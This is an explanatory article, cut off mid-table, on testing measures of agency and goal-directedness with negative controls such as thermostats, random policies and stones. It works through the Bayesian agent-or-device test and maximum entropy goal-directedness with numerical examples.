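# Negative controls for agency measures: testing them on thermostats, random policies and physical devices

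## What is an agency measure, and what would a negative control for it be?

An agency measure is a procedure that takes a system's behaviour, causal structure or internal workings and returns a score or verdict on how far the system is an agent, or how far it pursues goals. Some measures return a probability, some a number whose maximum depends on the task, and some a yes or no. Philosophers and biologists want them to help answer old questions about what separates an animal from a mechanism. AI researchers have a more practical motive. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built their measure because many concerns about harm from AI involve systems that pursue goals. One way to check such a measure is to run it on things that seem to have no agency and see whether the scores are low.

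Suppose a wall thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below 20 °C and off once the room is warm enough. An engineer feeds a record of its switching into a measure of goal-directedness that runs from 0 to 0.69 for a single choice between two options, and the thermostat scores 0.69. The score alone doesn't show which of three explanations is right. The measure may be at fault, giving high scores to mere regularity when it should detect the pursuit of a goal. The thermostat may be a poor test case, since somebody built it to keep rooms warm and the measure could be picking up the builder's purpose. Or the score may be right, and the common intuition that a thermostat has no agency may need revising.

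### Negative and positive controls

A biologist testing whether a drug kills cultured cells usually treats some dishes with only the carrier liquid. If those cells die, something other than the drug is killing them. These dishes are a negative control, a test case in which the property under study should be absent, so any sign of it counts against the method. Other dishes get a poison that reliably kills cells. These are the positive control, and if their cells survive, the experiment could not have detected a deadly drug.

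Epidemiologists often cannot leave out an ingredient, so they look in existing data for a variable that serves the same purpose. Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term in that field in 2010 and set two conditions, which *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates. The control must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome of interest. It must also share the bias structure of the variable it replaces, meaning the other factors that could produce a spurious association. *Risk of thrombocytopenic, haemorrhagic and thromboembolic disorders following COVID-19 vaccination*, a study of patients in Wales, used hip fracture as a negative control, because a vaccine is unlikely to cause one, and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, as a positive control. An apparent rise in hip fractures after vaccination would have been a reason to distrust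 the study's other results. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter on estimating causal effects, describes controls more generally as research questions "where the answer is already known".

Both conditions carry over to agency measures. The control has to lack agency, and it has to share with real agents the other features that might raise a score. A boulder lacks agency, but it does so little that it shares few of these features, and hardly any measure would give it a high score. A thermostat responds to its surroundings and holds an outcome steady against disturbance, much as an animal does. A low score for the thermostat is therefore better evidence for a measure than a low score for the boulder.

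The analogy is weaker when it comes to how researchers know the answer in advance. Bots and colleagues recommend checking product labels, trials, case reports and animal experiments before accepting a drug and an outcome as a negative control. There is no comparable evidence that a thermostat lacks agency. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, appeal to intuition, saying that most people would not want to conclude that a thermostat is a true agent. They also concede that some accounts, which define agency by what a system can do, would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, is stricter, and counts something as an agent only if it has perception, intent, a weighing of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback.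 So a negative control for agency is a case where people believe agency is absent, and that belief can be challenged as well as the measure.

A low score can also mislead. *Negative controls*, a methods article on the technique's caveats in epidemiology, points out that two opposing biases can cancel and leave a reassuring null result. An agency measure could likewise give a thermostat a low score because two errors offset each other.

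A false positive is a high score, or the verdict "agent", on a negative control, such as a stone classified as goal-seeking. Specificity is the share of negative controls that a measure correctly scores as lacking agency, so a measure that is right about 17 out of 20 has a specificity of 0.85. Calibration is how well the size of a score, or a stated probability, matches what it is supposed to express. If a measure is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the systems it labels agents with probability 0.9 are agents. High specificity is easy to achieve, since a procedure that returns zero for everything is right about every negative control, but that procedure fails on every positive control.

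### The intentional stance

Several of the formal measures derive from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, in *True Believers* (1981), of different strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the predictor works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, roughly as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, the predictor ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

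In Dennett's intentional stance, we predict an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We first work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world. These are usually the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. We then work out which desires it ought to have in the same way, and predict that it will act to further them in light of its beliefs. A person playing against a chess computer does this without effort when they reason that the machine will leave a knight alone because it sees that taking it would lose a rook.

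Dennett then makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. He saw that this could make everything a believer, even the lectern in a lecture room. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it is rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett rejects this case because the strategy adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and its supposed beliefs and desires were chosen to fit what it does.

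Dennett credits Robert Nozick with the objection that usefulness for prediction depends on who is predicting. Martians with unlimited skill in physics could predict human movements particle by particle without any talk of beliefs, so from their position humans would be no more believers than thermostats are. Dennett answers that the Martians would still be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires identifies what those movements have in common. He holds that adopting the stance is a free choice, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

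If success at prediction is an objective fact, we can try to compute it, and agency measures are attempts to do so. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises the physical and intentional stances and leaves out the design stance. It describes a device by how its inputs map to outputs, with no mention of a goal, and an agent by the function it optimises. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" covers its behaviour in a phrase, while the device description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. That makes the network a natural positive control. The thermostat falls between the two, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and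 "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short.

### The formal vocabulary

Most of the terms used in these measures come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to heat with probability 1 below 20 °C and 0 otherwise. The uniform random policy, which chooses every available action with equal probability, would heat half the time whatever the temperature. A utility function represents a goal by assigning numbers to outcomes. For example, it could assign 1 to every minute the room spends between 19 and 21 °C and 0 to every other minute.

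A Markov decision process is a model of the world in which a policy acts. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a utility function, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. For example, a model of a heated room could have two states, cold and warm, and a 90% chance that heating a cold room makes it warm by the next reading. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected total utility.

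To compare a prediction with behaviour, researchers use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the system actually did. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that guesses evenly between "on" and "off" assigns each observed choice a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats, while a model that is certain and right scores ln 1, or 0. MacDermott and colleagues subtract the expected log-likelihood of random guessing from that of the best goal-seeking model. In their running example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse has an expected log-likelihood of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options and the same ceiling as for the thermostat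 at the start. Ten such choices raise the ceiling to 6.9, so a higher score may only mean that the task involved more choices.

### Three families of control

The negative controls that researchers have used or proposed fall into three rough families, and each lacks something different.

Simple regulators, such as thermostats and wall-following robots, act on their surroundings in ways that look purposeful. The wall-follower that Orseau and colleagues describe picks its next move from a small table, using only its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Such devices do not learn or do anything like considering alternatives. Kagan and colleagues make this argument against the thermostat, which they say lacks internal dynamics for evaluating other possibilities and "merely reacts".

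The actions of random and constant policies do not depend on the situation. Examples are a switch set by coin flips and a heater stuck on. The heater's state is perfectly predictable, while the switch's can't be predicted better than chance. A measure that rewards predictability may therefore score the heater high and the switch low, even though they are equally aimless.

Passive physical processes include stones, bottle caps and memristors, which are electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to them. They do not choose anything, and whoever applies the measure has to decide what counts as their actions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace MacDermott and colleagues' mouse with a stone and ask whether it craves the cheese. The stone cannot move, so behaving optimally and behaving at random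 are the same for it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero with respect to a utility function it cannot affect, so the stone passes. But because the definition guarantees this score, running the control tests nothing. The same is true of the uniform random policy, which also provably scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard also object to how the measure treats a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every possible behaviour there scores zero, so the score does not distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is not.

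### Why false positives are the default

Dennett's lectern counted as rational because he chose a goal to fit its behaviour after the fact. A short proof in an appendix to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that this can be done for every policy in every Markov decision process. The paper is about what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect proxy for the intended goal.

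Take any deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in the same state, and write π(s) for the action it picks in state s. Define a utility function over states and actions:

u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The policy π receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so it is optimal. A policy that takes a different action from π in any state it reaches receives 0 there and ends with a lower total, so π's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The published version gives a reward of 0 for π's actions and −1 for all others, which lowers every policy's total by the same amount and so doesn't change their ranking.

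The following example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how little the proof requires of the system. A heater is jammed on, so its policy is "on" in every state. The tailored utility function assigns 1 to "on" and 0 to "off" at every reading, whatever the temperature, and each reading counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The jammed heater's total utility is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10. A working thermostat that alternates between on and off in the same room gets 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so the broken device scores nearly twice as high as the working one.

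Requiring predictive success doesn't help either. A model of an agent that maximises this utility function gives "on" a probability of 1 every time. Over ten readings its log-likelihood is 0, compared with −6.9 nats for guessing "on" or "off" with equal probability, so the heater gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions. A measure that tested only whether some goal fits the behaviour would therefore classify every deterministic control as an agent, giving it zero specificity on those controls.

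The same construction gives a different result for a random policy. The uniform policy takes every action with nonzero probability, so the published utility function assigns 0 to everything, and every policy is optimal for it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites an older result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Because such a goal permits every action, it predicts nothing, and a measure based on prediction will discard it. The goal tailored to the jammed heater permits exactly one course of action, so prediction alone gives no grounds for discarding it.

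Every workable measure therefore needs some further principle for telling goals that mean something from goals that merely copy the behaviour. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to such a choice, and Rajcic and Søgaard that goal-directedness has no objective measure at all. People who build measures have mostly tried one of four remedies:

- They penalise complicated goals, so that a utility function which spells out the behaviour case by case counts for less than "keep the room at 20 °C". In a neighbouring problem, working out what an imperfectly rational person wants, Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that simplicity cannot do the job alone.
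- They exclude the system's own actions from the goal and allow utility to depend only on states of the world, which is the route that MacDermott and colleagues take.
- They compare the goal with a rival description that mentions no goal, as Orseau and colleagues do with devices.
- They demand adaptation, a change in what the system does when its circumstances or its own past outputs change. Kagan and colleagues make a version of this a necessary condition for agency.

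## How does a Bayesian agent-or-device test score simple devices?

*Agents and Devices* fully develops one of these remedies, the comparison with devices. An observer records what a system senses and does, calculates how probable those actions would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues ran the test on three aimless behaviours, and it classified all three as devices. However, one of those results is weaker than it looks, and the same formulas give an ordinary thermostat a high probability of being an agent.

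### The two hypotheses

The experiments take place in a gridworld, a small maze of square cells. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay in place. The experimenters choose the triangle's path, so they know in advance whether it is aimless.

The observer doesn't know which of many possible device rules the triangle follows, so the device hypothesis is a mixture, an average of the probabilities that all the candidate rules assign to the observed moves. In the gridworld, a device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, there are 24 contexts. Each rule assigns a probability to every move in every context, and the mixture gives every rule equal weight.

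This average has a simple form. If the triangle has been in context c a total of T_c times and has made move i there T_c,i times, the context contributes

3! × T_c,1! × T_c,2! × T_c,3! × T_c,4! / (T_c + 3)!

and the product over all contexts is the device likelihood, M_d. Counting gives the same result one move at a time. The predicted probability of a move is one more than the number of times the triangle has already made it in that context, divided by four more than the number of visits. Suppose the triangle turns right on each of its first six visits to a context. The predictions for "right" are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9, which multiply to 1/84. In nats the six moves cost ln 84, or 4.4, compared with 8.3 for guessing among four moves each time.

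The agent hypothesis is a mixture of four goals with equal weights, one for each balloon. A goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 for everything else, and solving the maze as a Markov decision process shows which moves are best from each cell. Since agents make mistakes, there is also an error rate, ε. The agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and one of the other moves with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε either, so the mixture averages over every value from 0 to 1. For a path of T moves, of which T⁺ are best moves for a given goal, the average is

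1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways of choosing T⁺ moves out of T. If several moves tie for best, or several would be errors, the formula also divides by their number at that step. An agent that makes ten perfect moves, each the only best one, gets 1/11, a cost of 2.4 nats where guessing would cost 13.9. Averaging the results for the four goals gives the agent likelihood, M_g.

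Orseau and colleagues give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. They assume that either the agents or the devices can explain any path, "and nothing else". Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The likelihoods of the agent and device hypotheses are reported as negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction. Only the difference between the two numbers affects the probability that the system is an agent. That probability is 0.95 when the agent hypothesis's number is 3 nats lower, and 0.999 when it is 7 nats lower.

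### Aimless and purposeful paths

The paper reports one path of each kind. The first three are negative controls and the last three are positive controls.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Moving at random, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
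| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Changing goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |

Circling gives the clearest result. Random guessing would have a log loss of 25 × ln 4, or 34.7 nats. The balloon-seeking hypothesis predicts the circle slightly worse than that, while the device hypothesis has about half the loss. For the wall-follower, the paper reports 17.24 nats against "agent", although its two log-likelihoods differ by 25.46 nats. Either figure puts the probability of "agent" below one in ten million.

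The wall-follower's low score depends a good deal on the choice of candidates. Its table of moves uses only the two things that a device can react to in this gridworld, and is the paper's own example of a device. Orseau and colleagues concede that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", but reply that the path seems to lose its agency once we describe it as a simple reaction. The experiment doesn't compare those two descriptions, because none of the four candidate goals concerns walls. The test's design therefore almost guarantees that this control will pass, much as it does for the stone put in the mouse's place.

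Adding goals without limit would bring back the problem of tailored goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study systems only through their inputs and outputs. They prove that a system is deterministic if and only if its behaviour is the single best one for some environment and some condition for success. The theorem covers any deterministic wall-follower, and also a device that always runs in circles. They say their work "calls into question" whether anyone can in principle separate agents from non-agents as the 2018 paper does. Simon McGregor is an author of both papers.

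The positive controls show that the test can also identify agents. The triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would be enough, but it still scores as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactions would get there at all. The last path heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. With fixed goals, the agent hypothesis has a loss of 92.14 nats on this path and does much worse than the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues get the figure of 30.30 by allowing the agent to change its goal, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. This addition is reasonable because people do change their minds, and they report that it makes little difference on the other paths. However, they did not also allow the device to change its rule midway, and without the addition the test would have classified a purposeful path as a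 device.

### The random walker and the missing third hypothesis

A probability of 0.08 for the random walker looks like a clean pass. Orseau and colleagues do remark that random behaviour is hard to explain under either hypothesis, and that the best-fitting agent has an error rate of around 0.6. They don't compare the two hypotheses with plain guessing. A model that gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step has a cost of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats. The device hypothesis costs 141.64 and the agent hypothesis 144.11, so both predict the random walker worse than chance does. (The paper's table of contexts covers only 99 moves, presumably because the first has no last move to react to. Guessing 99 moves costs 137.2 nats, which puts the device hypothesis further behind.)

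Both hypotheses fit the walk poorly, and the 0.92 for "device" reflects a difference of only 2.5 nats over the whole walk. "Device" is arguably the right answer, since one candidate device gives every move a probability of 1/4 in every context. But the device hypothesis is a mixture that also spreads its weight over all the other rules. The walk passed through eight contexts with three free probabilities in each, so the hypothesis in effect had to fit 24 numbers to 99 moves. The agent hypothesis has a single error rate, but to imitate guessing it would need a rate of 0.75 in cells with one best move and 0.5 in cells with two.

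The obvious fix is to add a third hypothesis, "neither", under which every move is chosen uniformly at random. With a prior probability of one third for each hypothesis, the published likelihoods give about 0.95 for "neither", 0.05 for "device" and 0.004 for "agent". This calculation is not in the paper. The random walker would still pass as a negative control, and for a better reason, since "neither" describes it more accurately than "device" does.

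*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) explains that a model's posterior probability is the probability that it is true, given the priors and assuming that one of the models under comparison is true. If none of them is much use, a probability near one means only that the winner is "less useless than the rest". *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows how extreme the result can be by comparing two wrong models of a fair coin, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with 0.6. Although the models are equally wrong, one of them, determined by luck, has a posterior probability above 0.99 in about 73% of datasets after 1,000 tosses and in over 99% after a million.

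The random walker is not an exact parallel, because the device mixture contains the true rule, but the example is still a reason not to read much into one path. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, reanalysed a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, in which one model had a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times. Only 35% of the resampled datasets gave any model a probability above 0.99, and five different models reached that level. They also prove that, for linear regression, this instability grows with the flexibility that the compared models don't share. The gridworld hypotheses share very little, since one has separate probabilities for each context and the other has goals and an error rate. Nobody has reported how much the 0.92 would vary over a thousand random walks.

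Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend a procedure that would show how an agent-or-device test scores simple devices. They advise psychologists to include a model of people who press buttons at random, simulate data from every model, and tabulate how often each model fits best when another produced the data. In their example, five models choose between two slot machines over 1,000 trials. When they simulated the random model, it always fitted best. But in the noisier version of the example, when the random model fitted best, the probability that it had produced the data was only 54%, because noisy versions of the other models also look random. An agent-or-device test with a "neither" option would probably have the same weakness, and would sometimes label an agent that makes many mistakes as "neither".

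### Scoring a thermostat

Orseau and colleagues do not score the thermostat, but they treat it as a borderline case between device and agent, which suggests a probability near one half. The following calculations use the paper's formulas with two actions instead of four, and do not appear in the paper.

A thermostat takes 20 readings of a room, ten cold and ten warm. It always heats when the room is cold and switches off when the room is warm. The agent hypothesis gives equal weight to two opposite goals, keeping the temperature near the setting and driving it away. All error rates have uniform priors, as in the gridworld.

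Under the device hypothesis, each room state is a context with its own unknown probability of heating. Ten identical actions in one context have likelihood 10! × 0! / 11!, or 1/11, so the two contexts together give 1/121. Under the agent hypothesis, the thermostat makes 20 correct choices out of 20 for the goal of keeping the temperature near the setting, which gives 1/21. The opposite goal also gives 1/21. An agent that wanted to drive the temperature away but erred every single time would behave exactly like a thermostat, and the uniform prior gives an error rate of 100% as much weight as an error rate of zero. The average of the two goals is therefore 1/21, and

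P(agent) = (1/21) / (1/21 + 1/121) = 121/142 ≈ 0.85.

With 200 readings, the likelihoods are 1/10,201 for the device and 1/201 for the agent, and the probability of "agent" rises to 0.98. If the thermostat lacks agency, which some people dispute, this is a false positive that gets worse with more data.

The two hypotheses end up predicting the same behaviour, but their scores differ because the agent hypothesis reaches those predictions sooner. The agent hypothesis has one error rate for the whole record, so a correct choice when the room is cold raises the predicted chance of a correct choice when it is warm. The device hypothesis treats the two room states separately, so after ten correct choices in the cold, its prediction for the first warm reading is still 50:50. The thermostat scores as an agent because the agent hypothesis has one unknown number and the device hypothesis has two.

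To check this, suppose that the devices are instead four fixed rules: heat when cold, heat when warm, always heat and never heat. Each has a prior of one quarter, and all four share one error rate. The thermostat's own rule fits the record perfectly with an error rate of 0%, and the opposite rule does so with an error rate of 100%. Their combined weight is one half, so the device likelihood is about 1/42. The agent likelihood is still 1/21, so the probability of "agent" is two thirds. It stays there for 200 readings or 2,000, because both likelihoods now fall at the same rate. The agent hypothesis keeps an advantage only because half of the device hypothesis's prior went to the two constant rules. Without them, the rules and the goals make identical predictions and the probability is exactly one half. Orseau and colleagues had this even balance in mind, but it appears only when someone has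 matched the two hypotheses this closely.

The list of goals matters in the same way. Suppose the device hypothesis again has a separate unknown for each room state, as it did originally, but the agent hypothesis gains six goals that fit the record badly, such as keeping the heater on at all times. The two goals that fit now share a quarter of the weight, so the agent likelihood falls to about 1/84 and the probability of "agent" after 20 readings drops from 0.85 to 0.59. With twelve goals in all, it drops to 0.49 and the verdict changes to "device". The thermostat behaves the same way in every case. The probability falls only because the observer considered more goals before looking, including ones that the thermostat plainly doesn't have.

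But the extra goals only delay the result, because they divide the agent likelihood by a fixed amount while the advantage of having fewer unknowns grows with the record. With eight goals and 200 readings, the probability of "agent" is back up to 0.93. Mattei's general rule for large samples is that each free parameter reduces the log-likelihood of a mixture by about half the logarithm of the number of observations. The rule assumes that the best-fitting value lies inside the permitted range. A flawless thermostat's best-fitting error rate is zero, at the edge of the range, where the reduction is about twice as large. The odds in favour of "agent" therefore grow roughly in proportion to the length of the record, from close to 6 to 1 after 20 readings to close to 51 to 1 after 200.

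### A coin-flipping switch and a jammed heater

Two other controls for the same room are a switch that flips a coin at every reading, and happens to heat exactly half the time in each room state, and a heater stuck on. The table gives the probability of "agent" for each. As in the first thermostat calculation, there are two goals and a separate unknown for each room state. The last column adds "neither" as a third hypothesis with the same prior as the other two.

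| System | 20 readings | 200 readings | 200 readings, with "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Coin-flipping switch | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Jammed heater | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The jammed heater gets a very low score because the test includes only goals about temperature, and a heater that is always on takes the right action for those goals half the time. The previous section's tailored utility function made the same heater a perfect optimiser, so restricting the goals is enough to keep this control from scoring as an agent.

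The coin-flipping switch scores as an agent, whereas the random walker in the gridworld scored as a device. With only two actions, an agent that errs half the time behaves exactly like a coin flip, so both hypotheses can describe the switch correctly. Yang and Zhu note that when several models are right, Bayesian comparison favours the one with the fewest parameters, which here is the agent hypothesis. In this room, a long enough record of pure chance therefore looks like strong evidence of agency. After 20 readings, the negative log probability of the record is 15.9 nats under the device hypothesis, 15.2 under the agent hypothesis and 13.9 under guessing, so both hypotheses again predict worse than chance. Real coin flips would rarely split as evenly as these, and an uneven split would shift the figures somewhat.

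Adding the "neither" hypothesis corrects the switch's score after 200 readings, lowering it from 0.85 to 0.08. It doesn't change the thermostat's score, because guessing is very unlikely to produce 200 correct choices. A low score for a random policy is therefore not evidence that the test will score a regulator such as a thermostat correctly.

### Can better priors settle the thermostat's score?

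In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) interpret the test as a form of compression, in which agents are systems that we can describe more briefly by naming an objective. They object that this fails in simple settings. If a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy already has a very short description that nothing can shorten. A thermostat with two room states is hardly more complicated, so naming an objective compresses almost nothing, and the priors and parameter counts determine the score.

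Their other objection is that compression depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. Similarly, if a strip of scrap metal happened to bend with the heat and break a circuit whenever the room was warm, it would leave the same record as the designed thermostat in the worked example and would also score 0.85.

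For general use, Orseau and colleagues propose priors based on description length, in which a device or goal whose program takes ℓ bits would have a weight of 2^−ℓ. The observer would then no longer pick four balloons by hand, but the odds in favour of "agent" would have a ceiling however long the record is. This is because some device programs contain a general planner, which can take any goal as input and work out what an agent with that goal would do. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits.

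The paper considers a prior that also penalises computing time, since planning is slow. The agent hypothesis avoids this penalty for its planning, because the test solves for the best actions without counting the computation. The device penalty may then be so large that "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, the paper suggests doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, but it offers this as an example and doesn't derive it. None of the gridworld experiments uses these priors. A thermostat's score would be very sensitive to them, because the rule and the goal have descriptions of nearly the same length.

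Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling their result a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The thermostat calculation somewhat supports both views. A figure of 0.85 would be calibrated if half of the systems tested were agents of exactly the kind in one mixture and half were devices of exactly the kind in the other, but nobody has reason to think that about thermostats.

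Measures also differ in what they treat as the alternative to an agent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a similar ratio of likelihoods but have no class of devices. Their ratio compares how likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to come from a random draw among all possible policies. To test this, they generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each, solved half of them for an optimal policy, assigned random policies to the other half, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, and policies that scored as more goal-directed did so less often. The random policies serve as negative controls and are also part of the measure's definition. The ratio has no separate category for a wall-follower,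 whose rule is neither a random draw nor the solution to a reward that anyone chose.

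## How does maximum entropy goal-directedness score thermostats and random policies?

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gave the cheese-seeking mouse its score of 0.19. Like Xu and Rivera's ratio, MEG has no class of devices and compares a goal only with uniform guessing. A coin-flipping heater therefore scores zero, and a working thermostat gets the highest score its task allows. If a heater is stuck on, its score depends on which goal the modeller tests.

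### From a goal to a prediction

We can't predict how a system will behave from its goal alone, because systems differ in competence. A mouse that wants cheese may find it every time or only slightly more often than chance. MEG therefore uses a separate model of behaviour for each level of success.

For each expected utility that some policy could attain, the modeller takes the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain it. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are, so this policy is the most random way of doing exactly that well. MacDermott and colleagues base this choice on the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller assumes nothing beyond the stated constraint. The modeller then finds which of these policies best predicts the system.

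Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse gets it 80% of the time. The mouse might succeed 80% of the time on each side, or always on the left and 60% of the time on the right. The even policy has an average entropy of 0.50 nats, the most possible at this success rate, while the lopsided one has 0.34. The even policy is therefore the model of a cheese-seeker that succeeds 80% of the time. The lopsided policy includes a preference for the left that wanting cheese doesn't explain.

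In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(d | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where m ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U. The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the action that the system takes, o is what it observes, and n is the number of actions available. The first logarithm is the model's log-likelihood and the second is that of uniform guessing.

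For a single decision, every maximum entropy policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random. It nearly always takes the best action when β is large and positive, and the worst when β is large and negative.

In the paper's mouse example, cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, so the model's odds of moving towards the cheese are exp(2β) to 1. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which gives β = ln 2 and a score of 0.19. The perfect mouse scores 0.69, and its best β is infinite.

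Fitting β to the system keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utility function. A utility of +2 for cheese and −2 for none expresses the same preference as +1 and −1, but with β fixed at 1 it predicts a much more reliable mouse. MacDermott and colleagues report that β = 1 gives a log-likelihood of −0.018 for the doubled utility and −0.13 for the original, figures that fit a mouse that never errs. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, doubling the utility would lower the log-likelihood from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. When β is fitted, doubling the utility halves the best β and the score stays at 0.19.

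For a series of decisions, the models come from soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision and gives each action a value based on where it leads. Ordinary value iteration values a state by its best action. The soft version replaces this maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so inferior actions count a little too (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The algorithm then raises β if the system's average utility is higher than the model's, lowers β if the system's is lower, and stops when the two are equal.

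Under this rule, every system scores zero at β = 0, and as β moves away from zero, the score depends on the system only through its average utility. Two systems with the same average utility for a goal therefore get the same score for it, however differently they behave, which is why the lopsided mouse also scores 0.19.

### Why random policies and powerless systems score zero

MEG always gives a score of zero to the uniform random policy and to any system that can't affect the goal variable. Both results follow from the list of models. That list includes uniform guessing for every goal, because uniform guessing is the most random way to achieve its own level of success. No system can therefore score below zero. If the system itself chooses uniformly, no other model predicts it better on average, so it scores zero for every goal.

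If a system can't affect the goal variable, all its policies attain the same expected utility. The most random policy at that level chooses actions uniformly at random, so the score is zero whatever the system does.

Rajcic and Søgaard test the result about powerless systems by replacing the cheese with a black hole, into which the mouse falls whichever way it moves. They argue that it is unclear whether the theorem applies, because we could model the two moves as leading to different states of equal utility. For a fixed goal, the mouse scores zero whether or not we model the moves this way, because the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. The choice of model would matter if the goal were left open, since we could then find a utility function that assigns a higher value to falling in from the left.

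The guarantee for random policies covers only those that take each action with equal probability, such as heating on the flip of a fair coin. It doesn't apply to a switch that heats 90% of the time regardless of the temperature, even though that switch responds to the room no more than the coin does.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues ran their measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. At each step, wind pushes it one extra square up with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

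Each policy received two scores. The first uses the environment's reward as the goal. The second specifies no goal in advance and uses a small neural network to search for the utility function over states that gives the highest score.

The first experiment varied the policy's error rate ε, the probability that it acts at random instead of taking the best action. Scores are in nats.

| Error rate | Environment's reward | Open goal |
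|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
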